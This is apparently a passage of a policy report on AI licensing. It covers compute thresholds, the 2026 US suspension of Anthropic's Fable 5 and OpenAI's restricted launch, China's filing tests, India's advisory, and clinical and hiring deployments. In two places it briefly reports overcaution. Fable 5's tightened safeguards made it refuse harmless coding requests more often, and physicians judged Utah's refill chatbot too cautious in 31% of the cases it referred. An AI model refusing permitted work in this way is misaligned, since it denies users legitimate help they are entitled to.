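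The worry that Anthropic would benefit from rules that match its own practices is harder to dismiss. It has already begun working with evaluators inside the company, so a law requiring them would cost it less than a rival starting from nothing. That doesn't make the rule a bad one, since doctors campaigned against midwives partly out of self-interest and the licensing laws that followed still saved mothers' lives. But legislators should check that each requirement reduces a danger, and the regulator should accept other methods that reduce it equally well.

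*Frontier AI Regulation* also suggests that governments could consult a wide range of groups when writing the rules, rely on independent experts, rotate officials between roles, and make them wait before taking industry jobs. These protections are worth having, but an agency that deals with fewer than ten companies will still hear from those companies far more than from anyone else.

Politicians can also capture a licensing system and use it to punish a company they dislike. The risk is greater with a licence than with a stop order, because officials can harm the company just by failing to answer its application. A deadline for each decision and a quick appeal to a court would help.

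### Cheap models and published weights

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2023 that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. They thought it infeasible because the hardware and skills needed to build a powerful model keep getting cheaper, so a government would have to police more and more developers. They also thought it might make people less safe, because if a licence left only a few companies in the market, many products would depend on the same few models, and one flaw could expose them all. They preferred to strengthen defences against attacks.

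The first half of their argument has held up well. *Certified Safe*, which supports licensing, lists the declining value of compute thresholds as one of five deep difficulties. It gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter model that in late 2023 outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion parameters.

A licence can still give governments time to strengthen defences. The second half of Anthropic's framework covers measures such as screening orders for synthetic genes and stockpiling protective equipment.

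Relying on a few models is dangerous, but a licence required only for frontier models would add little to that danger, because the cost of building them already keeps most companies out.

Developers that publish their weights would lose most from licensing. *Certified Safe* recommends testing a model with the methods its users will have. People who download weights can remove the safeguards, so an open model would have to be safe without them. This would be fair, since some people would use the model that way, but it could keep the most capable open models off the market. Researchers would then lose models they can inspect, and hospitals and small firms would lose models they can run privately.

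A blanket ban on publishing weights would impose these losses even when a model is harmless. A better rule would refuse permission only if the model gave dangerous help that people could not already get from other published models. Since the best open models usually trail the frontier, most open models would get permission.

### Skill, delay and wrong approvals

If a regulator can't judge models, licensing does more harm than good, because the regulator will either approve whatever developers submit or hold everything up. *Frontier AI Regulation* warns that a lack of expertise also leads to regulatory capture, as officials come to rely on the companies for information. *Certified Safe* leaves open whether an agency could hire enough qualified people, and the small size of the EU's evaluation unit isn't encouraging.

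Amodei answers that the government could authorise private organisations to do the testing, as in Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, though officials would still need the expertise to judge the testers' work.

Delay matters more for AI than for aircraft because models go out of date quickly. *Certified Safe* assumed that developers release a new generation every one to two years, and proposed planning the tests while the model is still training to save time. A developer that finished a new model every two months would have the next one ready before a three-month review of the last was over.

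A rough calculation shows when a review is worth the delay. Suppose a model would bring the public $50 billion a year in benefits. Delaying it for 60 days would then cost about $8.2 billion. If the model could cause a $1 trillion disaster, the review would have to lower the probability of that disaster by at least 0.82 percentage points to be worthwhile. A review that halves the probability would therefore be justified only if the model had at least a 1.6% chance of causing the disaster without it.

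Few models are likely to be that dangerous, so a long review of every release would do more harm than good. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer must publish a new report if a model is materially more capable in one of the dangerous areas than anything the developer has released before, or if it has materially weaker safeguards. A licensing agency could use the same rule to decide which models need a full review. It should also let developers repair safety faults without taking the model out of use. Under *Certified Safe*, they would notify the agency first and, if the change was significant enough, a sample of the tests would be repeated while the model stayed available.

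The FAA, the model for many of these proposals, certified the Boeing 737 MAX while Boeing concealed what it knew about unsafe systems, and 346 people died in two crashes. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of fraud. The case shows why a regulator needs to repeat some tests itself.

Approval can also make a developer less careful if it protects the company in court, as the early version of California's SB 813 would have done. Anthropic's framework avoids this because complying with the federal rules would not give a developer immunity, or even a presumption that it had acted properly. Victims could still sue over a model the government had allowed.

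### Developers abroad

An American licence could cover a foreign company that sells its model in the United States. It couldn't stop a foreign government from training a model for its own use, or a foreign developer from publishing weights that Americans download. Carpenter and Ezell add that strict rules in one country may lead companies to build their laboratories and data centres in another. They think international agreement matters much more for AI than for drugs, because harm from a model can spread across borders so easily.

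Strict rules in one country don't always drive down standards in others. European countries used to regulate drugs more loosely than the United States, but they moved towards the American approach, and many observers now consider Europe stricter. That took decades, however, and drug companies, unlike military laboratories, had a strong reason to meet American standards because they wanted to sell to American patients.

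*Certified Safe* treats the possible loss of America's lead in AI as another deep difficulty. How serious it is depends on what the licence covers. A licence to deploy delays sales more than progress, because the developer can continue its research and train the next model while a regulator reviews the finished one. A licence to train slows the research itself. Amodei accepts some slowing, and wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Without such an agreement, regulators have to decide quickly on licences to train, or require them only for the few runs that pose dangers a later check could not catch.

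### Free speech

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, the requirement to get official permission before speaking or publishing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the constitution's protection of free speech covers computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A developer that wanted to publish its weights could claim the same protection.

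The free-speech claim is weaker for weights than for source code, since nobody can read billions of numbers as an explanation. Courts also distinguish between what a program expresses and what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code was speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. A government could similarly defend a licence meant to prevent models from helping with biological weapons or to prevent the theft of weights.

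A broader licence would be harder to defend in court. *Certified Safe* also proposes testing models for bias and misinformation, which a judge could easily see as the government deciding which opinions a model may express. Anthropic's shorter list of dangers is less open to that objection.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film licensing system. It held that a censor who wants to stop a film must promptly go to court and prove the case there, and may hold the film back only briefly in the meantime. Anthropic's option of making the agency sue, with temporary orders that lapse unless a judge upholds them, comes close to meeting those conditions. If courts decided that publishing weights was speech, a scheme that kept a developer waiting for months without a judge's involvement would not meet them. Congress could reduce the risk by setting a short deadline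 for each decision and requiring the agency to defend any refusal in court.

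## What happened when governments controlled the release of AI models?

In the summer of 2026, the US government held back the leading models of two companies, although Congress had passed none of the proposed licensing laws. It used an export licence to hold back Anthropic's model and asked OpenAI to hold back its own, which OpenAI agreed to do. China has approved chatbots before their release since 2023. India announced a permission rule in 2024 and dropped it two weeks later.

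### A voluntary framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models were "covered frontier models". In the same 60 days, officials had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government would help choose the partners.

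The order adds that the section does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* read this as ruling out an "FDA for AI", though it noted that a compulsory system would need such a benchmark. An article in Just Security argued that a compulsory system would also need statutory authority, without which courts would quickly stop it.

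The disclaimer only prevents officials from citing this section as their authority for a licence. The order doesn't forbid them to use powers they already have, and another clause expressly preserves those powers. The Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### Eighteen days of licensing

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations, for defence against cyberattacks.

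At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, the company switched off both models for everyone.

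The stated reason was a report that Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specifics. The company objected that the finding was minor, that other public models could do the same things, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts.

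On June 26 a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The letter did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, for users the government had approved, while Fable 5, the version meant for the public, remained unavailable.

The department withdrew the whole requirement on June 30. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that a licence was "no longer required". Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had by then tightened the model's safeguards, which made it refuse harmless coding requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to future models and their safeguards,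 and a significant amount of computing power. A licensing agency could have written such promises into a permit, where rivals and the public could read them.

### Is using a model an export?

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds the department cited. One is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets officials tell a particular company it needs a licence where its product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

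Officials often send private letters of the second kind to companies that export chips, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called this letter's breadth unprecedented. The letter applied a regulation about a few countries' spies to every foreign national, such as a Canadian accountant in Ohio without permanent residence.

It's also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. Giving a foreigner controlled technology can count as an export even in the United States, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable's users see its answers but never its weights or source code. The department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not in itself an export. Congress was also considering a bill to bring remote access under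 export controls, which suggests that existing law doesn't cover it.

The government's best reply is that users can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned about Chinese laboratories doing this. But the regulations don't apply the same reasoning to ordinary software. Engineers can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet giving a foreigner in the United States the finished program doesn't count as an export. The legal case for the June 12 letter was therefore weak, though a court might have hesitated to overrule officials on national security.

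Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued in Washington on June 23 to have the order cancelled and signalled that it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. The complaint argued, among other grounds, that the department had exceeded its powers under the export control statute. The department withdrew the requirement a week later, which left the court little time to decide whether the order had been lawful.

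### OpenAI waits for a green light

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still off. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

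OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it released the model to roughly 20 partners. Its executives could not explain how the White House was approving customers. They sent the government a list and got feedback on it, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. Government scientists ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public 13 days later, on July 9.

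OpenAI and the White House describe these events differently. OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government, and its chief executive spoke of a "collaborative back and forth" with cabinet members, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). But a White House official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

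A week later, CNBC reported that the government was also taking over decisions about who gets early access to models. Anthropic and OpenAI had each chosen which organisations could use their most powerful cybersecurity models before others. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the government would have to approve those lists under a new programme called Gold Eagle. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. CNBC relied on unnamed sources, so its report is weaker evidence than the Commerce Department's letters.

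### Rules the public can't read

Officials finished the voluntary framework at the start of August and presented it to selected companies at the White House on August 4, but did not publish it. Axios later reported that attendees could not scan or photograph the document, so the companies are partly working from memory.

The public knows about the framework through people who attended or heard about the meetings. They told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit its own employees' access. The limit on employee access improves on many earlier proposals, which overlooked what companies do with unreleased models.

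The framework leaves out open models. If its purpose is to prevent irreversible harm, open models need covering more than closed ones, because a developer can't recall published weights as Anthropic recalled Fable 5. The exclusion may not help the companies that make open models either, since some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

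Keeping the framework secret also favours the companies that saw a draft and sent back changes, while smaller developers don't know whether it covers them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. It was still secret on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

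The Congressional Research Service identified other weaknesses before the framework was finished. A major developer could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find the dangers. The order also provided no new money for the work.

### Was it a licence?

The June 12 letter meets the test for a licence because Anthropic could not lawfully give foreign nationals access without prior permission, which the department could refuse. Although the letter required permission only for foreign nationals, in effect Anthropic also needed it to serve Americans, because it couldn't tell the two groups apart.

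The request to OpenAI wasn't licensing, because no law stopped the company from launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. As far as outsiders can tell, the August framework isn't licensing either. It isn't certification, because the government doesn't publicly state that a model has met a standard. It also isn't registration, because it doesn't create a public list of developers like the one New York's register will provide.

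Many people still call the result a licence in all but name. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic, the steps together amounted to licensing even though no single one did. Conner wrote both this article and the October one, so they are not independent. Nolan reported that Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, also called it a "de facto licensing regime". One senior AI executive used almost the same words.

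A rough calculation shows how a request can work like an order. Suppose that waiting 13 days for a full launch costs a developer $10 million a day, or $130 million. If it launches without waiting, the government may force it to switch the model off for 18 days. Because customers would already depend on the model, that would cost $30 million a day, or $540 million. The developer should wait if it thinks the chance of such an order is more than about 24%. Few companies would have put the chance that high before June 12, but a company with a similar model might well have done so afterwards.

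Some evidence supports the official view. One person told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the government on the release since before Anthropic switched off its models, so fear of the same treatment can't be the whole explanation. The same person said officials intervened because of what the model could do. No developer is known to have refused a request, so nobody knows how the government would respond to a refusal.

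On balance, "a licence in all but name" is a fair description of what OpenAI faced in June and July, when a rival had just lost its models and officials were approving customers one by one. It less clearly describes the framework since August. Outsiders could settle the question only if they knew whether a developer has launched a covered model without taking part and, if so, what happened next.

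### China's filing system

China calls its system "filing", which sounds like registration. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion have had to assess the service's security and file its algorithm. Companies that use AI only for research or internally don't have to file.

The older rules on algorithms, which the 2023 measures refer to, let a company file within ten working days of launching a service. In practice, officials expect companies to complete the filing for generative AI before launch. The company tests its own model and applies to its provincial internet regulator, which reviews the documents and tries out the model. The national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, then reviews the application itself and can send it back. By the classification test this is a licence, specifically approval regulation,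 because permission depends on tests of the product.

Unlike the American framework, the Chinese system has published tests. Under a technical document from February 2024, companies had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Testers would put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of its answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a set it was supposed to answer. The last requirement prevents a model from passing by refusing everything. But the tests mostly concern what a model says, with political content first on the list of risks, so they would reveal little about whether it could break into a power company's computers.

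The process is still not fully predictable, even with published numbers. An employee of one start-up told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that the whole process took months. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until August 31, partly because it had to wait for the rules themselves. These are only two cases, and the regulator doesn't publish how long applications take or how many fail.

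The system has not stopped companies from entering the market. The regulator had admitted 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. Start-ups such as Zhipu and MiniMax were among the first. A business that builds an app on an approved model can use a simpler local registration, which spares many small firms the full tests. But one company can file several services, and the count excludes companies that gave up or never applied. The market is crowded despite the licence, but these figures do not show whether the licence affected entry.

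### India's two-week rule

In an advisory on March 1, 2024, India's ministry of electronics and information technology told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users "under-tested" or unreliable AI models. It also told them to label those models as fallible.

As worded, the advisory created a licence, but it set no test, application procedure or deadline for a decision. Every chatbot makes mistakes, so almost any model could count as unreliable. Lawyers also doubted that an advisory could bind anyone. Three days later, after protests from entrepreneurs, a minister wrote on social media that the rule was meant for large platforms and not for start-ups. The advisory did not contain that exception.

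On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory with one that kept the labelling requirement but no longer required permission. The permission requirement had lasted two weeks, which is too short to measure any effect on safety or market entry. The episode does show how easily a government can announce a licence before deciding the criteria for granting it.

| Case | Legal force | Published test | Time | Type of rule |
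|---|---|---|---|---|
| US letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Binding | None | In force for 18 days | Licence |
| US request to OpenAI, June 2026 | None | None | 13 days before public launch | Informal licensing |
| US framework, August 2026 | Voluntary | None; the benchmark is classified | Review of up to 30 days | None of the three tiers, on the official account |
| China's filing system, since 2023 | Binding | Yes, with pass marks | Months, in reported cases | Licence |
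| India's advisory, March 2024 | Doubtful | None | Replaced after 14 days | Licence on paper |

### How informal licensing fails

Under informal licensing, a developer has to wait for officials' approval in practice, although no law requires it. Its great advantage is speed. The Commerce Department acted three days after Anthropic's launch, whereas Congress would have needed months to pass a law. If Fable 5 had been about to help criminals shut down hospitals, acting that quickly could have saved lives. Officials can also reverse such a decision quickly, as they did in both countries.

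But speed is much less valuable if officials act on a mistake. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation and expert staff for what he called an "almost vibes-based system". Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks because of a finding that, according to Anthropic, weaker models could reproduce. Anthropic has the most to gain from that claim, but the government has published no evidence against it, so the dispute is hard for outsiders to judge.

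Without published criteria, a developer can't know what will satisfy the government. Anthropic had tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government before the launch, but the testing gave the company no approval it could rely on afterwards. A developer in this position may delay a harmless model, or spend money on whatever officials last complained about, even if other dangers are worse.

Unequal treatment is hard to prove with only two companies. Anthropic had to withdraw models it had already released, whereas OpenAI received a request before its launch. Timing might explain the difference, since OpenAI launched later and officials had learned from the first case. But Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk, and nobody explained why Commerce had singled out its models. A public standard would protect Anthropic from retaliation and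 officials from being suspected of it.

The same power could let a government choose who uses a model. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of a president who secretly lets one political party use the newest models before an election, but not the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, though if the list of approved users were secret, the excluded party might never find out.

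Companies also have limited ways to appeal. The executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, and Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual court review of agency actions. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers, as Legion did, but a lawsuit is slow compared with an 18-day ban. If the government only makes a request, there may be no decision to challenge. A developer that expects to need officials' goodwill for its next model also has good reason not to sue, and a customer, rather than the developer, went to court over Fable 5.

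China's system shows that a formal licence doesn't solve all of these problems. It has written tests and a known regulator, yet companies can still fail without understanding why, and the government uses the tests to control political speech. But because the rules are formal, critics can read China's pass marks and argue that the tests measure the wrong things, which nobody outside the process can do with the American benchmark.

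The need to keep some details from attackers doesn't justify hiding the whole framework. The government could publish who decides, how long they have and how to appeal without revealing any test questions. Just Security suggested that Commerce could also explain what kind of threat it saw in Anthropic's models, what a developer must do to remove it, and whether other companies' models were likely to face the same restrictions.

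## Which tier fits businesses and professionals that deploy AI?

Most businesses that deploy AI don't need a new registration, certificate or licence. The damage they can do depends on what they use the model for, and existing law covers many of those uses. A few uses call for a register or a licence, and deciding who should hold it is the difficult part.

There are also far more deployers than frontier developers. If officials spent 20 hours on each licence application, they would need 200 hours for ten developers but 20 million hours for a million deployers, which is a year's work for about 11,000 people. Many deployers, such as doctors, lawyers, banks and airlines, also already hold a licence that a regulator can take away.

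### One model, three uses

An advertising agency, a recruiter and a clinic might all pay for the same model. The agency would use it to draft adverts, the recruiter to screen job applicants, and the clinic to advise patients on their medication.

An advertising agency that uses a model to draft adverts needs none of the three tiers. A bad advert mostly hurts the agency, which can read the draft before publishing it. If the advert makes a false claim, laws against deceptive advertising apply whether a person or a model wrote it.

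Registration suits hiring software if the company that makes it must also file pass rates for men and women. Job applicants don't choose the recruiter's software and may not know about it. Suppose the software passes 30% of men but only 24% of equally qualified women. A rejected woman can't discover this from her own case, and neither can a recruiter with 50 applicants of each sex, because a gap that size often arises by chance in such a small group. A software company that pooled results for 5,000 of each would see it clearly, and if it had to file them, rejected applicants could sue under discrimination law. A licence would be excessive for most hiring tools, because courts can compensate people and regulators can order changes.

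Licensing fits the use of AI for medication advice, because wrong advice can kill a patient who has no way to judge it. A doctor who checks the model's advice and makes the decision already has a licence, but the case is harder when the model makes the decision alone.

### When software does licensed work

Existing licences work well while the professional stays in charge. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York didn't need an AI law to fine two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Likewise, an airline that uses AI to plan its maintenance must still meet FAA requirements.

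But a professional licence assumes that its holder does the work. A faulty model can harm more patients than a careless doctor, because it can repeat one mistake in every clinic that uses it. Regulators also can't punish a model with a fine or the loss of a career, so a person or company has to be accountable for its mistakes.

The FDA treats clinical AI as a medical device and has cleared more than 1,000 tools, mostly for narrow tasks. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, proposed licensing generative AI somewhat as states license clinicians. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out the steps:

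1. The system passes technical tests for each skill it will use, in place of a doctor's board exams.
2. It works under supervision in approved health systems, in place of a residency.
3. The licence lists what it may do, for which patients, and how independently.
4. Each hospital decides which of those tasks to allow on its own site and can switch the system off.
5. The system repeats updated tests every year, and a board can order repairs or suspend the licence.

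Ideally a new federal board would run the scheme, though the FDA could do the initial testing and state medical boards could handle discipline. The supervised period is the best part of the plan, because it tests the system on real patients before anyone relies on it without supervision. The yearly test is weaker, since a developer may update the model several times between tests. *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial in the same journal, identifies two further difficulties: deciding who is responsible for the system, and finding regulators with enough expertise. Responsibility is hard to assign because one company may build the underlying model, another adapt it, and a third add software.

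The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, avoids some of this difficulty by licensing the company that runs the service. AI that only provides information would need no licence, AI that suggests options would need one only for critical or urgent conditions, and fully autonomous AI would always need one. The company would have to carry insurance, and the state would have to decide on each complete application within 90 days. Licensing the company is better than licensing the software, because a company can pay damages and lose its business. The licence should still name the tasks and model version it covers.

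Lawmakers in at least two states introduced similar bills in 2026. Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026) reported opposition from a group of independent physicians, whose lobbyist said licensing boards already have rules that evolve with medicine. Miller (2026), in *House Bill 945*, rated Idaho's bill negatively and counted its new 11-member board as an expansion of government.

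### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has already let a chatbot do work that the law reserves for licensed professionals. In October 2025 the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, whose prescription renewal service launched in January 2026. The chatbot confirms a patient's identity, looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database and asks about the patient's health. It can then renew any of about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

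The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that an agreement "does not license AI companies to practice a regulated profession". Bressman disagrees, and told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license" (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). Under the classification test, Bressman is right that this is a licence, though it is temporary and allows one company to do one task. Doctronic needed permission that the state could have refused, and the state can end the agreement at any time.

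Federal law also limits prescribing to licensed professionals, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its treatment plans matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. The company's founders co-wrote the study, which covered urgent care rather than prescription renewals. The trial therefore began with a physician approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. In later phases, the chatbot would send renewals directly to pharmacies and physicians would check samples.

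Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a physician. The first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and either the first or a second physician agreed with 97%. Physicians thought the chatbot had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it referred.

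For every 1,000 requests, the chatbot would therefore recommend about 720 renewals. Neither physician would consider about 22 of these appropriate based on the information the chatbot had gathered. If physicians checked only a 10% sample, as Fierce Healthcare describes for the second phase, they would see about two of those 22.

Those 22 renewals would not necessarily harm anyone. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic's own analyses of the disagreements rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at most. Physicians also disagree with each other. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reported that reviewers agreed with the chatbot as often as they agreed among themselves. But the sample was small and the reviewers worked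 for Doctronic, so the independent review the state has begun will be more informative. The state also had no robust evidence of benefits at three months.

Utah originally let Doctronic apply for the second phase after 250 renewals in total, but now requires 250 in each group of medicines. That is an improvement, but even if physicians found no dangerous errors in 250 renewals, the true rate of such errors could be as high as about 1.2% at the usual 95% confidence level. Checking a larger share of renewals at the start of the second phase would help catch errors that the first phase missed.

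### Europe's rules for high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act sorts uses by risk instead of waiting for companies to ask for exceptions. Its "high-risk" list includes hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. The act also covers AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that sells the system or puts its name on it.

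Before selling a hiring tool, the provider must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works and make human oversight possible. The provider itself then checks that the tool meets these requirements (a "conformity assessment") and enters it in an EU database. For software that advises on treatment, EU medical device law usually requires an outside body to do this assessment, and that body can refuse a certificate.

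The recruiter that uses the tool has lighter duties. It must follow the tool's instructions, have a trained person oversee the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants about it. Public authorities must also register their own use of most listed systems. Before using some systems, public bodies and banks that score borrowers must assess the effects on people's rights.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to cover hiring tools from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect days earlier postponed the date. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates.

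| Use | Who has the main duties | What must happen first | AI Act duties start | Closest tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting adverts | Nobody, under the high-risk rules | Nothing | Not applicable | None |
| Screening job applicants | The provider of the tool | The provider assesses and registers it | December 2, 2027 | Registration |
| Advising on medication | The provider of the software | Usually, an outside body certifies it | August 2, 2028, though device law already applies | Approval regulation |

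The act therefore treats the three uses much as the theory suggests. It also distinguishes drafting an advert from using AI to target a job advert at particular people, which counts as high-risk because it affects who hears about the job. The weak point is that providers of hiring tools assess their own products. A provider that doesn't look for bias can register its tool without reporting any, so regulators will need to repeat some of the tests.

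### Professions that keep AI out

Illinois took nearly the opposite approach to Utah's. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of August 2025 is, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, one of the first laws to prohibit AI in therapeutic decision-making. The act allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy. They may use AI for notes and scheduling, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000 each. In effect, Illinois requires a licence to provide therapy, and an AI service cannot get one however well it performs.

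Such a law protects people in crisis from an untested product, but it also shields therapists from a cheap competitor, as older licences have done in other trades. The ban may do little for the people most at risk, because someone who can't afford a therapist can still confide in a general chatbot that doesn't claim to offer therapy. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots instead requires them to disclose that they are AI and limits what they may do with personal information. That is probably too weak for a service that treats serious illness, but a trial like the one for prescriptions could test whether such a service deserves a licence.

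Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) also objected to the prescription trial. In a letter to the state, they called for its immediate suspension and complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the launch. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgement, because a patient may have developed side effects or need a different dose.

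Doctors may be right even though they have an interest in keeping this work, and the consumer group Public Citizen supported the board's request. The state can also test their argument by counting how many such problems the chatbot misses. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials refused to suspend the trial because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, and noted that the board's role was advisory. The officials later formed a joint working group with the board. Utah is right to consult the profession without giving it a veto, but it should have started before the launch.

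The Cicero Institute's answer to professional self-interest is less convincing. According to its summary, any rule restricting what AI may do would need a two-thirds vote. The bill gives four of the board's nine seats to experts in fields such as health technology and AI, which is enough votes to block a restriction. Companies, rather than doctors, could then capture the board, although the bill's text leaves the final decision to a state official.

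AI can also let people do work that normally requires a license they don't hold. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes another Utah trial, which tests whether dental hygienists with an AI tool can make certain diagnoses without a dentist.

### Signing without checking

Many laws rely on a licensed person to catch the AI's mistakes. In Georgia, for example, health insurers may not use AI to refuse care unless a licensed provider reviews and approves the decision, according to Holland & Knight (2026). But an insurer could give one doctor 300 refusals to review in an eight-hour day, which leaves 96 seconds for each. If the AI is usually right, the doctor may soon approve its refusals without checking them.

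Utah's agreement makes this problem worse. The state assures patients on its website that a licensed physician remains responsible and that the standards for physicians are "untouched". But in the signed agreement, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the licensing division promises not to discipline a physician who relies on the chatbot if the physician only lends a name to the renewal and doesn't deal with the patient. Patients can still sue, and the company must have insurance or cover the claims itself. But because the physician can't lose a licence merely for lending a name, the name on the prescription protects patients less than it appears to. This will matter most in the later phases, when that physician may never see the request.

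One remedy is to acknowledge that the physician is not really making the decision. Bressman and colleagues propose holding the supervising clinician and hospital liable for higher-risk tasks, and making the developer liable as the system gains independence.

Where people still review the AI's decisions, regulators can test the reviewers. They could slip 20 known errors into a month's cases, and a reviewer who approved ten of them would be missing half. A second reviewer also helps. In the first stage of a Utah trial of AI acne treatment, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. Two reviewers who each missed half of the errors independently would together miss a quarter, but the gain would be smaller if both tended to trust the AI in the same cases.

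### The cost to small deployers

Paperwork costs a small business a larger share of its revenue than it costs a large one. A $20,000 compulsory assessment would take 2% of revenue from a recruiter that earns $1 million a year, but only 0.002% from a company that earns $1 billion. Exempting small businesses would solve that problem but leave their job applicants with less protection, even though a biased tool can unfairly reject them just as easily.

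The company that sells the tool should bear the main duties. If testing costs $500,000 and the company has 5,000 customers, each customer's share is $100. The company also has enough data to find a bias that no small recruiter could detect. The EU mostly follows this approach, and lets small providers use simpler documents and pay lower assessment fees.

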